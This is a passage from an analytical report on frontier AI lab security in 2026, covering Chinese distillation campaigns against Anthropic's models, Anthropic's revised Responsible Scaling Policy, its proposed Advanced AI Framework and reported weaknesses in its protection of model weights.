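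Only Anthropic holds the records behind these numbers, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But the US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies, five of which are among Anthropic's seven. MeriTalk reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024, and that the targets also included models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies likely acted with the Chinese government's awareness, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that China's government rejected the claims, and PC Gamer reports that its embassy had called a similar White House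 accusation in April "pure slander".

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner pointed out that Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics commonly distil companies' models for research. These campaigns stand out for their fraud and scale. They show that Chinese labs badly want the abilities of American models and will break the rules to get them, but not that anyone has entered a lab's network or learned how it trains its models. Even Claude's hidden reasoning comes from the finished model and doesn't contain the code that trained it. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood also distinguished distillation from the long-established methods of economic espionage.

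The campaigns don't show that the secrets are safe. A company that already had Anthropic's methods would have less need for 151 million exchanges, but a developer needs good training data as well as good methods and could be stealing both. A stolen method is also very hard to detect, because the original stays where it was and a rival that starts using it can say it had the same idea. The public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim than Amodei's "may be succeeding."

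### Would the methods spread anyway?

Amodei gave his audience good reasons to doubt that theft matters much. He said that OpenAI had produced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and then train on their own thoughts, and that other companies, including Anthropic, had since made their own advances. All of this had happened in about six months. He described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce "the same kind of engineering innovations" as the leading American labs. People also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Amodei worked at Google and then at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

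So most methods will eventually reach rivals, and security can only delay this. The value of the delay depends on how close the race is. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the largest lead the United States could hope for was about two years, and that it might spend six months of that making its models safe. If one stolen method is worth four weeks, a spy who stole thirteen would erase a year of the lead. Someone who doubts that the lead matters, or that labs would use it for safety, has much less reason to worry about these thefts.

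Secrecy also slows research down. A lab that keeps a method secret has to tell fewer of its own staff about it, so some may repeat a colleague's work, and scientists outside the company can't test or build on the method. Amodei would publish some research and guard the rest. Anthropic has published its research on what happens inside AI models, and he said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy its safety methods. This is a sensible distinction, but some discoveries belong in both groups. A better way to check a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and cheaper to train.

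Suspicion is likely to fall mostly on Chinese researchers, whom American labs need. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was concerned about authoritarian governments, not Chinese people, and that his "number one hope" for DeepSeek's engineers was that they would come to work in the United States. If they did, they would bring DeepSeek's methods with them, so American labs also benefit when staff move.

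Anthropic also had an interest in giving this warning. At the same event, Amodei called export controls the most important policy for US national security, and fear of Chinese spies makes such controls easier to defend. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that alarming disclosures also help to sell the company's products. But Amodei didn't blame DeepSeek's success on theft, which would have been an easy way to argue for controls. When ChinaTalk asked about reports that DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model, he said he hadn't looked closely and couldn't tell whether they were accurate. This makes his warning look sincere, though it could still be wrong.

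### From secrets back to weights

Amodei's remark about secrets only a few lines long was somewhat unusual for him. In his ChinaTalk interview, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he talked about stolen models instead. He was also more specific about the remedy than he was at the Council. He wanted US counterintelligence to help keep foreign states from getting the most powerful models, and he expected models to become good enough at cybersecurity to help defend themselves.

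Amodei's long essays of 2026 do not develop the point about secrets. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, proposes five defences against the use of AI by autocracies. The first is to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China, and protecting labs' methods is not among the five. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later that year, calls for companies to have strong security standards "that protect their model weights" and to work with the government against major threats, but it does not mention algorithmic secrets.

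Amodei may have judged that it is easier to write a rule about weights than about methods. An inspector can check where a file is, who can open it and how fast someone could copy it to an outside machine. A rule on methods would have to define which ideas count as secret and govern what thousands of engineers may tell each other and their next employers.

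## The 2026 proposals: from asking for help to asking for binding rules

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and made its own promises less firm, on the grounds that one company can't do enough alone. For the same reason, it asked in June for laws that would require every large AI developer to secure its models.

### What Anthropic stopped promising alone

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other labs did. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

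Anthropic attributed the change partly to ambiguous evidence about risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, which gave governments and rival labs little reason to act. Federal policy had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's example was security, and it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

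The argument is stronger for security than for many other safeguards. Suppose three labs have models of about equal ability, and one spends a third of its budget on security while the others stay at SL3. A foreign intelligence service will steal from one of the other two, so the careful lab falls behind its rivals and the world is hardly safer. The argument weakens as one lab pulls ahead, because a thief can't get the best model anywhere else.

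The RAND quotation only partly supports Anthropic's argument, because it is about SL5. The highest level Anthropic recommends for the industry is roughly SL4, which RAND did not call impossible.

### SL4 for the industry, research for Anthropic

The gap between the two lists is clearest in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| What the models can do | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
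|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights | Keep or improve ASL-3 |
| Replace the scarce experts who could develop new types | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Roughly SL4 | Exploratory security research, and AI analysis of records of all critical development work |

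The last row is the most relevant to espionage. A state that stole such a model could use it to design weapons or build better AI. Anthropic therefore recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use stolen weights to make a catastrophe much more likely. It also recommends that the developer restrict its own staff, including the chief executive.

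Anthropic itself promises "moonshot R&D for security", research into unusual ways of resisting the best-resourced attackers. The plan does not specify a security level that the company must reach. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company may revise, describes two such projects. In one, engineers ran ordinary workloads in prototypes of a highly secure environment to see how much productivity they would lose. They did not focus on the physical security that a real facility would need. The other project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which helps more against tampering than against theft.

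In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of this work from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements first. That was probably sensible for a company still short of SL4. Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks, which RAND requires at SL5, were feasible within one or two years. By October it was more hopeful and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

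Critics can fairly call this a loosened commitment. Anthropic had promised adequate safeguards before going ahead, and now promises to research them and publish its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies closely, saw a similar pattern in Anthropic's plans for slowing AI development. He wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but take the other steps only if the whole industry did. He also thought Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

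Anthropic did retain some conditional promises to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold in the last row, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards or wait. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, when theft is most worrying.

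In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Disclosure makes weak security easier to criticise but does not prevent theft.

### The duties in the June framework

If competition makes a voluntary promise too hard to keep, a law that binds every competitor is the obvious remedy. Anthropic (2026) proposed one in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground until they pass safety tests. He had previously favoured transparency laws because the risks were too unclear for precise rules. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved capable enough at hacking to threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

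The rules would apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test would exempt small companies, including one that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, so Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

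Each of these developers would have to run a security programme that protects its weights, computing infrastructure and internal development work from both outsiders and insiders. It would have to publish a general description of the programme and give a government agency the details on demand. It would also have to hire specialists to attack its defences regularly, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness the specialists found and whether it had fixed them. Anthropic wants trials in which government agencies run or join these tests, which would partly answer Jeffrey's complaint that hired testers are weaker than state hackers.

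Outside evaluators, and partners with special access to a model, would need matching security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The paper dates the breach to the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. Unauthorised access to a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the case shows that a lab's security depends partly on people it doesn't employ.

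A developer would have to report the theft or malicious alteration of its model weights within 15 days of discovering the incident or having good reason to suspect one. The agency would pass the report to other federal agencies and the national laboratories, and the report would be exempt from public records laws. The requirement would make it harder for a company to hide a theft, but 15 days is too long for a warning, because the same hackers could attack other labs in that time.

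A lab would not have to report the theft of an algorithmic secret, even one of Amodei's hundred-million-dollar ideas, unless the theft came with one of the listed harms. The framework mentions algorithmic secrets only as something that security tests should cover. The 15-day rule also does not cover distillation. Anthropic instead proposes channels where developers can share information about distillation attacks and defences with the agency and each other.

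### A duty without a level

The framework says that security should be "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but doesn't specify a RAND security level, although Anthropic's own policy recommends roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models. Amodei argues against detailed rules because, in his experience with the Responsible Scaling Policy, 95 per cent of the effort can go into requirements on a fixed list that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits the biggest risks. A company can correct such mistakes in its own policy faster than Congress can correct them in a law.

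That is a good argument against listing specific security measures in a statute, but it is less persuasive against specifying the kind of attacker a lab must be able to stop, as RAND's scale does. Without such a standard, a developer and the agency could disagree for years about what "robust" means.

The penalties leave a similar gap. The agency could seek fines for failing to test models, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but not for weak security. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. A company would also have to certify each year that it had followed its published framework, and it would face penalties for lying. But a company that honestly described a modest security programme and carried it out might face little risk of a penalty.

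Anthropic also offers stronger options, under which the agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing further models. The agency could act if a risk assessment found a significant danger of catastrophe from the models "as deployed". A regulator might argue that this includes the danger of theft, though the phrase fits misuse by customers better. Adding inadequate security to the list of violations would make it clear that the agency could act on it.

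### What remains of the 2025 requests

The framework contains fewer of the 2025 requests than one might expect from the same company fifteen months later.

| Request in March 2025 | Nearest proposal in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classified and unclassified warning channels | Two-way sharing of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, and a government unit to track misuse and distillation of AI cyber capabilities; no mention of classified channels |
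| Work with US and allied agencies to monitor rivals' AI | None for rivals' AI in general |
| Higher intelligence priority for rivals' AI | None |
| Faster clearances | None |
| NIST standards for clusters | A general security duty, with no cluster standard |
| NIST standards for confidential computing | None |
| Security incentives through procurement | Direct legal duties |
| Study of highly agentic models | Mandatory testing for loss of control |

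Anthropic may still want the help it did not request in the framework. The framework covers what the law should require of developers and how society can withstand biological and cyber attacks, so a request for faster clearances would have been somewhat out of place. Amodei does say in his essay that labs should work with the government against major threats.

Anthropic's framework goes further than the 2025 list by asking for legal protection for developers that share threat intelligence and defences against distillation with each other and the government. It also asks for antitrust exemptions, though it mentions them only for sharing intelligence about biological and similar threats.

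A stronger regulator also has more power to punish a company it dislikes, which Anthropic had reason to care about in 2026. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. The framework would bar the agency from treating a developer worse on unrelated grounds, and one option would require the agency to go to court before imposing penalties. Conflict with the government could make a lab reluctant to describe its defences in detail, but these disputes did not end cooperation. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had told the government about newly found weaknesses in cryptography before announcing them. According to Constantin, Anthropic also has a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the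 CIA.

### How well Anthropic protects its own models

Anthropic conceded much of the case against its security in its August 2026 risk report. Faisal writes that the company considered its protection inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic put two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could stop these attackers and that it was investing heavily to change this. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so the gap had lasted more than a year while the models became more valuable to steal.

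On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported the security reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Its sources for the ratings were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider can't see most of a company's controls, though an outsider may also miss weaknesses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) makes clear that the rating covers each company as a whole, so some models may be better protected than others.

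Anthropic's own documents make the rating believable. ASL-3 doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, so the company could easily fall just short of SL3 even with excellent defences against outside criminals.

Two former US officials drew different lessons from the ratings. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who had studied both companies' security, argued that they would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist expertise. Anthropic had requested similar help in March 2025.

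Rosen also said the companies themselves would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. These steps could slow down research, as Mehta reports, and competition discourages a lab from taking them alone. Rosen's own list therefore supports Neuberger's conclusion.

### The November threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It announced this in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

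The policy sets out two ways to cross this threshold. One is for AI to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. This trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. A doubled rate would therefore mean a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9) in a single year.

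Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows for both expected and observed acceleration.

The consequences for security are modest under version 3.4. The industry recommendation of roughly SL4 now applies, but Anthropic has not bound itself to follow it. Its own plan calls for the exploratory research, the close monitoring of development work and a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert. The strict rule on outside review covers only reports that include a model over the threshold and leave out important information. Anthropic could argue that no released model has triggered that rule yet, since its decision concerned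 future models.

On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic was delaying its next large training run until at least January 2027 and had introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers could use a newly trained frontier model. A pause gives the security team time to catch up, but it doesn't make existing models harder to steal. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its planned security improvements by 1 July 2027, nearly eight months after it declared the threshold met.
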